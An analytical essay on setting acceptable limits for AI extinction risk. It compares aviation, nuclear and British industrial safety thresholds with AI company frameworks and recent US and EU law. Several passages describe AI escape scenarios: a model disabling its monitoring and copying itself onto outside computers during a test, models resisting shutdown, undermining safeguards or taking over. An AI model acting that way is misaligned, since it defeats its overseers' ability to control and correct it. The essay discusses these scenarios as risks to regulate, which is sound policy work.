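Maximin and its alternatives compare options, while a burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inadequate. People who agree on how much risk is acceptable can still disagree about who bears that burden. Suppose everyone accepts a risk of up to 1%, and the evidence is consistent with any risk from 0.1% to 20%. The developer may go ahead if critics have to show that the risk is above 1%, but must wait if the developer has to show that it is below 1%, because the evidence isn't enough to show either.

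Yampolskiy and Hunt invoke the precautionary principle to put the burden of proof on companies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that this burden requires absolute certainty. Developers would have to meet an agreed standard of proof, and the choice of standard matters as much as who has to meet it.

Putting the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to investigate their own models. A company whose products count as safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to know about their dangers. This incentive is especially important in AI because companies hold most of the evidence. Outside critics could not have found the January break-in, for example, because the evidence was in Anthropic's own records.

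A developer could meet the burden of proof with a safety case that puts the risk below the limit even after allowing for doubts about the case's assumptions. For a superintelligence, that would probably require a well-tested theory of which goals training produces, and no such theory exists yet.

If a model disabled its monitoring and copied itself onto outside computers during a controlled test, critics would have strong evidence of danger, but not proof that the risk of extinction was above 1%. The most direct evidence, an actual takeover, would come too late. Critics who must prove danger may therefore fail to do so in time even when they are right, while developers who must prove safety may never be able to release an AI that is in fact safe. Wrongly permitting a release could kill everyone, a greater loss than the many deaths that needless delay could cause.

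Companies can object that they are already building AI, so a ban is the new proposal. It is fair to ask the ban's supporters to show that it would work and would not start a war, but their failure to show this would not be evidence that AI is safe.

The burden of proof can also be shared. Critics would first have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and developers would then have to supply the information needed to assess it. Meanwhile, regulators could treat a model as dangerous without believing that it is. Toxicologists do something similar when they set limits for people by dividing the dose that animals tolerate by a safety factor, usually 100. They don't believe that people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals, and they can change the factor when they get better evidence.

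## Risk limits in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous technologies

If AI developers had to show that the risk of extinction was below a limit, somebody would have to choose the limit. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants chose theirs decades ago, and people who want strict rules for AI often use the same numbers.

The most famous limit is aviation's. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as having no working flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft.

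Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits the risk to each person. Under its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for members of the public who bear it for society's benefit, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. British nuclear regulators use the same two figures for the public (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

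In the table below, the American nuclear figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the dam figure from the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the western states. An expert group convened by the European Science Foundation proposed the Mars figure in 2012.

| Event | Limit | Counted per |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 1 in a billion | flight-hour |
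| Death of a member of the British public: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | person per year |
| Death of a member of the British public: broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | person per year |
| Prompt death of someone living near an American nuclear plant, from an accident there | About 1 in 2 million | person per year |
| Severe damage to an American reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | reactor per year |
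| A large early release of radioactivity from an American reactor | 1 in 100,000 | reactor per year |
| Failure of a Bureau of Reclamation dam | 1 in 10,000 | dam per year |
| An accident that kills 50 or more people at a British chemical site | 1 in 5,000 | site per year |
| Escape of an unsterilised particle from a Martian sample | 1 in a million | mission |

Most of these limits are guidelines, and HSE asks readers to apply common sense when interpreting its own. The limit on the escape of Martian material applies to particles as small as a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre, whether or not they carry life. Nobody can estimate what a Martian organism would do on Earth, but a limit on escape doesn't require that estimate.

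### Where the numbers came from

Aviation's risk limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that design faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore wanted Concorde to have fewer than one accident from such faults per ten million flight-hours. Adding up the probabilities of every conceivable failure was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight-hour.

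The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so the risk to the whole aircraft can be much higher. Suppose an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 failure conditions, each exactly at the limit. Its chance of disaster in a year is then about 1 in 3,300, three times the American limit for severe damage to a reactor's core. The FAA says its probability figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because, combined with its other rules, they have produced aircraft that are acceptably safe in service.

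HSE chose one in a million by comparing it with everyday risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 100, so an extra one in a million hardly changes it. People accept similar risks to have gas and electricity or to fly. The American limit for people living near a reactor is set by a similar comparison, at 0.1% of the average American's risk of death from all other accidents.

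The upper British limits originated in a long public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish how much nuclear risk it considered tolerable. HSE recalls that many experts thought the public could not understand such figures, or did not want to. It set the limits of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public with the most dangerous industries in mind, and says they "rarely bite" because most industries do much better.

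### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk between the two British limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new valve that costs £1 million would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing 0.2 deaths on average. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve's benefit is worth £400,000, and it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, an inspector might consider a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, or £1.2 million, so the company would have to buy the valve. The company would also have to repeat the assessment whenever better or cheaper equipment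 became available.

Apart from exceptional cases, HSE rules out any activity whose risk is above the upper limit, whatever its benefits. If ALARP were applied to AI without such a limit, a company that had taken every reasonably practicable precaution could release a model with a 10% chance of causing extinction.

HSE also wants inspectors to consider how many people could die at once. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, part of its advice on Britain's rules for major chemical hazards, quotes guidance that this should affect what counts as grossly disproportionate. However, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not forcing companies to pay for risk reductions when the only concern is the number of people who might die together. HSE expects companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

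### How engineers show that a design complies

No test programme could last long enough to confirm a rate of one in a billion hours, so engineers calculate it. In a fault tree, they start with the disaster and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must all happen at once to cause the disaster, and add the probabilities of failures that could each cause it alone.

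Suppose an aircraft crashes if all three of its hydraulic systems fail in the same hour. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, all three fail together once in a billion hours. But if part of an engine also breaks loose and cuts all three once in ten million hours, the total risk rises to about one in ten million per hour, 100 times the limit. Something like this happened in 1989, when fragments from the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crash killed 112 people.

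The FAA wants manufacturers to look for causes that could defeat several systems together, such as fires, bird strikes and maintenance errors. With rare exceptions, it also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. Manufacturers cannot justify a design by calculating that the failure has a one-in-a-billion probability if experience shows that it can happen.

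Engineers can't test every state of a complex aircraft computer system, so the FAA accepts evidence of a careful development process instead of a calculated failure probability. The process must be stricter where a failure would do more harm. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features rather than probabilities, because emergencies vary too much.

After certification, mechanics inspect aircraft for hidden faults, crews report incidents, and investigators study crashes. Certification and these later checks can still fail. In 2018 and 2019, two FAA-certified Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty data from a single sensor made the flight software push the nose down. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that led the FAA to ask manufacturers for clearer records of failure modes and of how quickly pilots would react to them.

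### Do the industries meet their limits?

British industry meets HSE's limits easily. In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 and one miner in 15,000 died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Over five years in the 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million annually, while the limit for the public is 1 in 10,000. But an average over the whole population doesn't show the higher risk that some people face. HSE was still concerned about gas because some landlords endangered their tenants by avoiding paying for safety checks.

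Nuclear power's record is less reassuring. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three accidents that severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If every reactor had exactly met the American limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number would be two. Three or more would still happen by chance about a third of the time, so the record doesn't prove that reactors have missed the limit, but it doesn't show that they have met it either, especially as the tsunami at Fukushima caused meltdowns in three reactors. Many of the reactors were outside the United States and never had to meet this limit.

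### Many deaths at once

Limits on each person's risk have strange implications when a hazard could kill everyone at once. If an AI system had a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction each year, each person's annual risk of dying from it would be the same, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's standard. A system at HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would have about a 1% chance of causing extinction within a century.

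For accidents with many victims, regulators use a frequency–number curve, or FN-curve. It plots how often accidents kill at least *N* people against *N*, usually on logarithmic scales. A regulator can set a limit by drawing a line on the same graph and requiring the curve to stay below the line.

The slope of the line shows how much the regulator dislikes large accidents. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Accidents that kill 10 to 100 people can then cause as many deaths on average as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000. With a slope of −2, the larger accident must be 100 times as rare, so large accidents add much less to the average number of deaths. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants have used a slope of −2.

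HSE publishes one point for such a line. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Extending the line through that point with a slope of −*a* gives a limit of

*F*(*N*) = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*)^*a*

| Deaths | Yearly limit with slope −1 | Yearly limit with slope −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
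| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion (about 10⁻¹²) | 1 in 130 billion billion (about 10⁻²⁰) |

The limit that Kent derived from British nuclear waste rules, about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for killing everyone, lies between the two.

None of these figures deserves much trust as a limit for AI. HSE's point comes from a single case, the refineries and chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk remaining after improvements was only just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium. Extending it to extinction means multiplying the number of deaths by 160 million, so the resulting limit depends almost entirely on the slope. Making the slope steeper by 0.1 divides the limit by nearly seven.

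Using the line this way also means treating extinction as a very large industrial accident. Extinction would leave nobody to recover and would prevent all future lives, which is a reason for a stricter limit. On the other hand, a limit can be too strict compared with the risks people already live with. HSE's broadly acceptable level is about a ten-thousandth of a person's ordinary risk of death. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of very roughly one in a million a year. Applying HSE's ratio to that risk gives a limit of one in ten billion a year, which is 80 times looser than the limit from a slope of −1. This calculation is no more authoritative than the others, but it shows how much the limit depends on which part of HSE's reasoning one extends.

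### Stuart Russell's figure

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gives a shorter argument for a much looser limit. Whitworth quotes it in a late-2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Russell says that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

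Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives the nuclear figure as one in a million, rather than one in ten million. Neither matches the American regulator's limit for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Designers of some new reactors calculate risks below one in a million, but the world's reactors as a whole have had three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. A rate of one in ten million per reactor per year would have produced 0.002 on average.

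Russell also gives no reason in the interview for making extinction only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown. A meltdown might kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island, or thousands of people over several decades, while extinction would kill eight billion. A risk of one in 100 million a year therefore means 80 deaths a year on average. Russell's range is 800 to 8,000 times looser than HSE's criterion would be if it were extended with a slope of −1, so that the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths.

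The comparison with today's AI also has a problem. Whitworth reports that technology executives estimate a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, but these aren't yearly figures. Dividing 10% by Russell's limits gives a ratio of ten million to 100 million. His ratio of 100,000 to a million fits a yearly risk of 0.1%, or a 10% risk spread evenly over a century.

Russell's conclusion still holds after most of these corrections. If we start from the regulator's figure of 1 in 10,000 and keep his factor of 10 to 100, the limit for extinction becomes 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. A yearly risk of 0.1% would still be 100 to 1,000 times too high. The exact limit matters only to someone who thinks the risk is very small. For example, a person who puts it at 1 in 10 million a year would allow AI under the corrected limit but forbid it under Russell's.

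Regulators can license reactors one at a time because a meltdown at one plant does not destroy the others. A limit on extinction risk from AI would have to apply to the total across all developers.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An engineer who draws a fault tree for an aircraft has a complete list of its parts and knows how most of them fail. Engineers still missed faults in the DC-10 and 737 Max, but they could trace each crash to particular parts and change the design. In a talk, *AI*, Russell (2024) contrasted this with current AI, whose developers can't make high-confidence statements about its safety. He compared them to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry people and can't explain to the regulator why the birds sometimes eat their passengers.

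Even the first steps are harder for AI than for an airliner, which has far fewer possible uses. Safety engineers usually begin by stating what a product is for and what counts as part of it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers of general-purpose AI must also consider uses they didn't intend, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

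Fault trees also rely on failures being unplanned. The timing of a hydraulic leak, for example, doesn't depend on whether the backup system is working. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question-and-answer session, makes a related point about malicious users, who, unlike earthquakes, look for weaknesses. A capable AI could do the same, so multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards would be a poor guide to the risk.

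Established industries also learn from disasters. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA's latest rule on aircraft systems, aims partly to reduce risks revealed by accidents and incidents in service. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit started from a measured accident rate, and HSE's limit for 50 deaths came from an existing industrial site, so engineers had some reason to think they could meet both. AI has had incidents to learn from, including the break-ins of 2026, but there is no record from which anyone could derive a rate of extinction. Russell told Whitworth that one AI company's chief executive expects no effective regulation without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Regulating AI after such a disaster would follow the pattern of other industries, but it would be possible only if the disaster left people able to respond.

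AI companies can object that a risk limit is no use if nobody knows how to measure the risk. According to Stellar Moments, Russell answers that regulators would not accept this excuse from the makers of aircraft, medicines or nuclear plants. He is right that not knowing a product's risk is normally a reason to withhold a licence. But if regulators demanded a figure today, it might mean little. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits for AI could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and they advise against basing a decision on any such estimate alone.

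Regulators could still borrow the aviation safety rules that don't depend on estimating a probability, such as the rule against single points of failure. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, one configuration error was enough to connect its models to real computer systems. Such a rule would have required a second barrier, however unlikely the error seemed beforehand.

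## Risk limits for AI in company policies and law

AI companies have published rules about when a model is too dangerous to train or release. The best-known rules specify which capabilities in a model require the company to add safeguards, rather than limiting the probability of a disaster. The laws passed since 2025 largely build on these rules.

### Two kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is the estimated probability and severity of harm above which an activity may not proceed. For example, a company might decide that a new model must not add more than one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, such as being able to guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, that triggers required safeguards. Koessler and colleagues compare these two thresholds with a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training.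 The EU's AI Act uses computation as a first filter and puts stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

People care about how much risk a model poses, but its abilities are much easier to test. Abilities are only part of the risk. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is less dangerous if only vetted scientists can use it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would first choose a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and use it to look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it when deciding what to train or release.

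Suppose the limit is one in 1,000 a year, as above. The company guesses that 50 people a year would seriously attempt an attack with its model's help, and that today's model gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of success. The total risk is then about one in 20,000 a year, well within the limit. A later model that gave each attacker a one-in-10,000 chance would raise the total to about one in 200, five times the limit. The company should therefore set its capability threshold at the point where each attacker's chance reaches one in 50,000, and it needs a test that shows when a model reaches that point.

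Nobody knows whether the right number of attackers is 50 or 500, or how to turn a test score into an attacker's chance of success. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues hesitate to let risk estimates alone decide anything. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an estimate above the limit might instead oblige a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

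In a 2026 review of the field, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are better at capturing whether a harm is possible than how likely it is. Companies also often leave out a safety margin, the review found, although a test can easily miss some of what a model can do. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Although this immaturity is a good reason to doubt any particular buffer, it is also a reason to want a large one.

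Companies also tend to judge biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they rarely explain how to combine the results. If a model carries five independent risks, each just under 1%, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 5%. American regulators of rocket launches similarly used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, but they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

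### What the companies have promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could use risk estimates, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all based their policies on capabilities. The table compares Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

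| Company | Examples of triggers | Standard for going ahead | If a rival is less careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI that could replace all the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | A "strong argument" that AI won't cause catastrophe, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Promises to delay only in some situations |
| OpenAI | AI that helps novices make known biological weapons, or that fully automates AI research | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | May lower its safeguards, on conditions |
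| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and AI research | A safety case that an internal body finds adequate | Its own measures may depend on what others adopt |

None of the three gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk more loosely, as existential threats or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

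Risk estimates given in words can be read as very different numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that it is "very unlikely" that a model's behaviour is severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take these phrases to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a 2% chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 90%, which leaves 0.01%. Both readings are reasonable, but the first implies 200 times as much risk as the second.

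Defining a capability is hard as well. Anthropic and OpenAI define automated AI research differently, so they could disagree about whether the same model had reached the threshold. Anthropic would count AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 it clarified that the second test would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace flat. OpenAI's threshold would be met by a superhuman AI researcher, or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, if that pace lasted several months.

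OpenAI sets full thresholds only for dangers that it can measure. Its framework has them for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not for a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to undermine the safeguards around it. An AI would need some of these abilities to take over, but OpenAI treats them as "research categories", partly because it considers its account of the danger immature. If it finds that a highly capable model can undermine safeguards, it requires safeguards that would still hold.

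Company policies have changed most on what to do if rivals are careless. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now argues that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

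Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. These promises don't cover the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is what people usually mean by an AI race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to.

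OpenAI may relax its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but the last one requires little if the other developer's safeguards are weak.

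### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to a chosen baseline. Measuring it makes sense when AI worsens a danger that already exists. If terrorists can learn something from a library, a model that repeats it adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk for dangers such as cyberattacks, as long as the increase is measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

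A limit on added risk doesn't cap total risk if the baseline includes other AI models. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 1% without AI, and each company may release a model only if it raises the chance by no more than 0.5 percentage points. The first model adds 0.4 points and passes. The second adds another 0.4 points and also passes, because its baseline already includes the first. After ten such releases, the yearly chance is 5%, though every company has kept to its limit. If the baseline were always the world without AI, the second model would fail, because the two models together add 0.8 points.

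If either of two equally capable models would give a terrorist all the help he needs, withdrawing only one would not reduce the danger. Each therefore has a marginal risk of zero and can be excused on that basis, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger.

Ziosi and colleagues report that companies use various baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and their competitors' models, and they warn of a "boiling frog" effect in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. A similar rule in European transport requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. Railways can use that rule because existing trains have a long safety record, which a competitor's six-month-old model lacks.

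The marginal-risk argument is least convincing for loss of control. A second model may add little to the risk of terrorism, since a terrorist needs only one that helps. But each separately trained model might have dangerous goals of its own. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one does is 19%, so the second adds nine percentage points even though the first is just as dangerous. It would add nothing only if both had exactly the same flaw. Koessler and colleagues likewise treat rogue AI as a new risk, with no existing level to compare it to.

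Anthropic's argument still has some merit, because a careful company that stops may lose its influence over regulation and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The risk is that every company reasons this way and each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic has put some checks on its own use of the argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that elects most of the board's members must both approve. The company must also say publicly when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

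### What the law counts as catastrophic

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Every company that signs it must assess four risks, including loss of control. Each company defines its own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code also requires a safety margin, in case tests miss some of a model's abilities or people get around its safeguards. A company may give its risk estimate as a percentage range or as just a word, such as "moderate".

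California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a numerical definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. These thresholds apply only to severity. A 1% chance of killing 51 people and a 1% chance of killing everyone are both catastrophic risks, and the statute sets no maximum acceptable probability for either. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, but a company whose framework openly accepted a 5% risk of extinction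 would appear to comply.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including in its definition of catastrophic risk. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, adds annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, but auditors can't check compliance with a probability limit if the policy doesn't set one.

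The Code and the California and New York laws set no numerical limit on the probability of extinction or loss of control. All three depend heavily on policies that companies write for themselves. GovAI describes these company frameworks as a foundation for all of the rules, and when OpenAI (2026) explained how it meets the Californian and European requirements, it kept its *Preparedness Framework* as the basis. A company that weakens its policy may therefore also weaken its legal obligations.

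### When someone has acted

The US government has gone further than any of these texts by restricting specific models, but it hasn't published a risk limit. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government has decided how much risk is acceptable, or what level it would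 allow.

In August, OpenAI slowed its model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under the company's own thresholds. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It also expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

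In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first to meet the Critical threshold and called for stronger safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have met the threshold, the company was still promising a revision. The threshold led OpenAI to act, but the company had to work out part of its standard for continuing after the dangerous model existed.

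Anthropic followed on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the chief executive's announcement that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said that no incident had prompted the training delay.

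Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. So the delay gives governments almost no extra time to prepare. It could still lower the risk if the company uses the time to improve its security and alignment, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

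### For and against a number

The main objection to a numerical limit is that risk estimates aren't good enough to compare with it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. For example, an estimate of 0.3% looks like a measurement even when someone got it by multiplying five guesses.

Guesses are also easy to adjust. Suppose a biological attack requires five steps, and a company's experts give an attacker a 30% chance of completing each one if the earlier steps succeed. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If the experts say 20% instead, which would be no easier to refute, the total falls to 0.03%. A company with a limit of 0.1% has a reason to prefer the lower guesses. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, so that no assessor estimates the total. This helps only if the company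 can't choose assessors for their optimism.

Amodei has a different objection, that AI isn't a gamble with fixed odds because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. On this view, the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. This is true, but it isn't a reason to reject a risk limit. An airliner's risk also depends on how people build it, and a limit is meant to make them build it better.

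One argument for a numerical limit is that companies already accept some probability of disaster whenever they release a powerful model, and leaving the number out doesn't make their judgement more reliable. A company that has spent heavily on training has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is "sufficiently" small, and a limit chosen beforehand makes that harder. A number also gives other people something definite to object to. Many people who wouldn't object to a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk would protest if a company wrote that it accepted a 1% chance of killing everyone.

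Applying a limit doesn't require a precise estimate if the risk is far above it. Hubinger's estimate, for example, is more than five times Aaronson's 2% limit, so refining the method is unlikely to matter much to someone who accepts both figures. A company can reply that Hubinger's figure covers everyone's AI and its own next model adds only a little, but that repeats the marginal-risk argument.

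The limit would therefore have to cover the whole industry, and no company can set one for its rivals. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set it. Suppose governments allowed a total risk of 1% over a decade and expected 50 major releases. Dividing the total equally, as the British authority did with Concorde's failure conditions, would allow each release a risk of 0.02%. Nobody can measure a risk of extinction that small, so inspectors would still need capability thresholds to decide what to allow. But they could judge whether those thresholds were strict enough to meet the limit, which is impossible under a policy without one.

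## Weighing extinction risk against the benefits of AI

Most people would accept a higher limit on the total risk from AI if they expected greater benefits from it. Aaronson's Faust parameter is the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. His own is 2%, partly because AI might remove other threats to humanity.

### Risks that AI might remove

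If survival were all that mattered, AI would be worth building when it removed more risk than it added. Suppose AI has a one-time 2% chance of causing extinction and, if all goes well, ends every other threat to humanity. If those other threats have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the protection must last about 200 years to make up for the 2%. If their risk is only the natural extinction rate for a mammal species, very roughly one in a million a year, the protection must last 20,000 years.

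Aaronson's reason is therefore only as strong as the danger from human inventions, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. These could easily kill a large part of humanity, but Vermeer's work at RAND suggests that killing everyone would be much harder.

The calculation also assumes that people must build AI now or never. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, instead asks how long to wait. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for advanced AI.) Humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than that year's risk from everything else. Suppose AI's risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while other threats have a 0.1% yearly chance of ending humanity. The first year of research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, ten times the risk of waiting.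 Waiting stops being worthwhile after about 22 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%. If the yearly risk from other threats is one in a million, waiting remains worthwhile for almost 90 years.

Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people would gamble more, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. Presumably a technique that makes AI somewhat safer could persuade such people to deploy AI sooner.

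### Growth against survival

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his simple model, AI raises economic growth to a rate *g*, but each year it is used, it has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. People choose only when to stop using it, and they then keep the standard of living they have reached.

Let *u*(*c*) be the value of a year of life to someone who consumes *c* worth of goods and services, with death counting as zero, and let *u*′(*c*) be the value of a little extra consumption. Another year of AI adds *gc* to consumption, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). It also loses *δ* × *u*(*c*) on average. The size of the population and the length of the future cancel out, because they multiply both sides equally. AI is worth using until

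*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*

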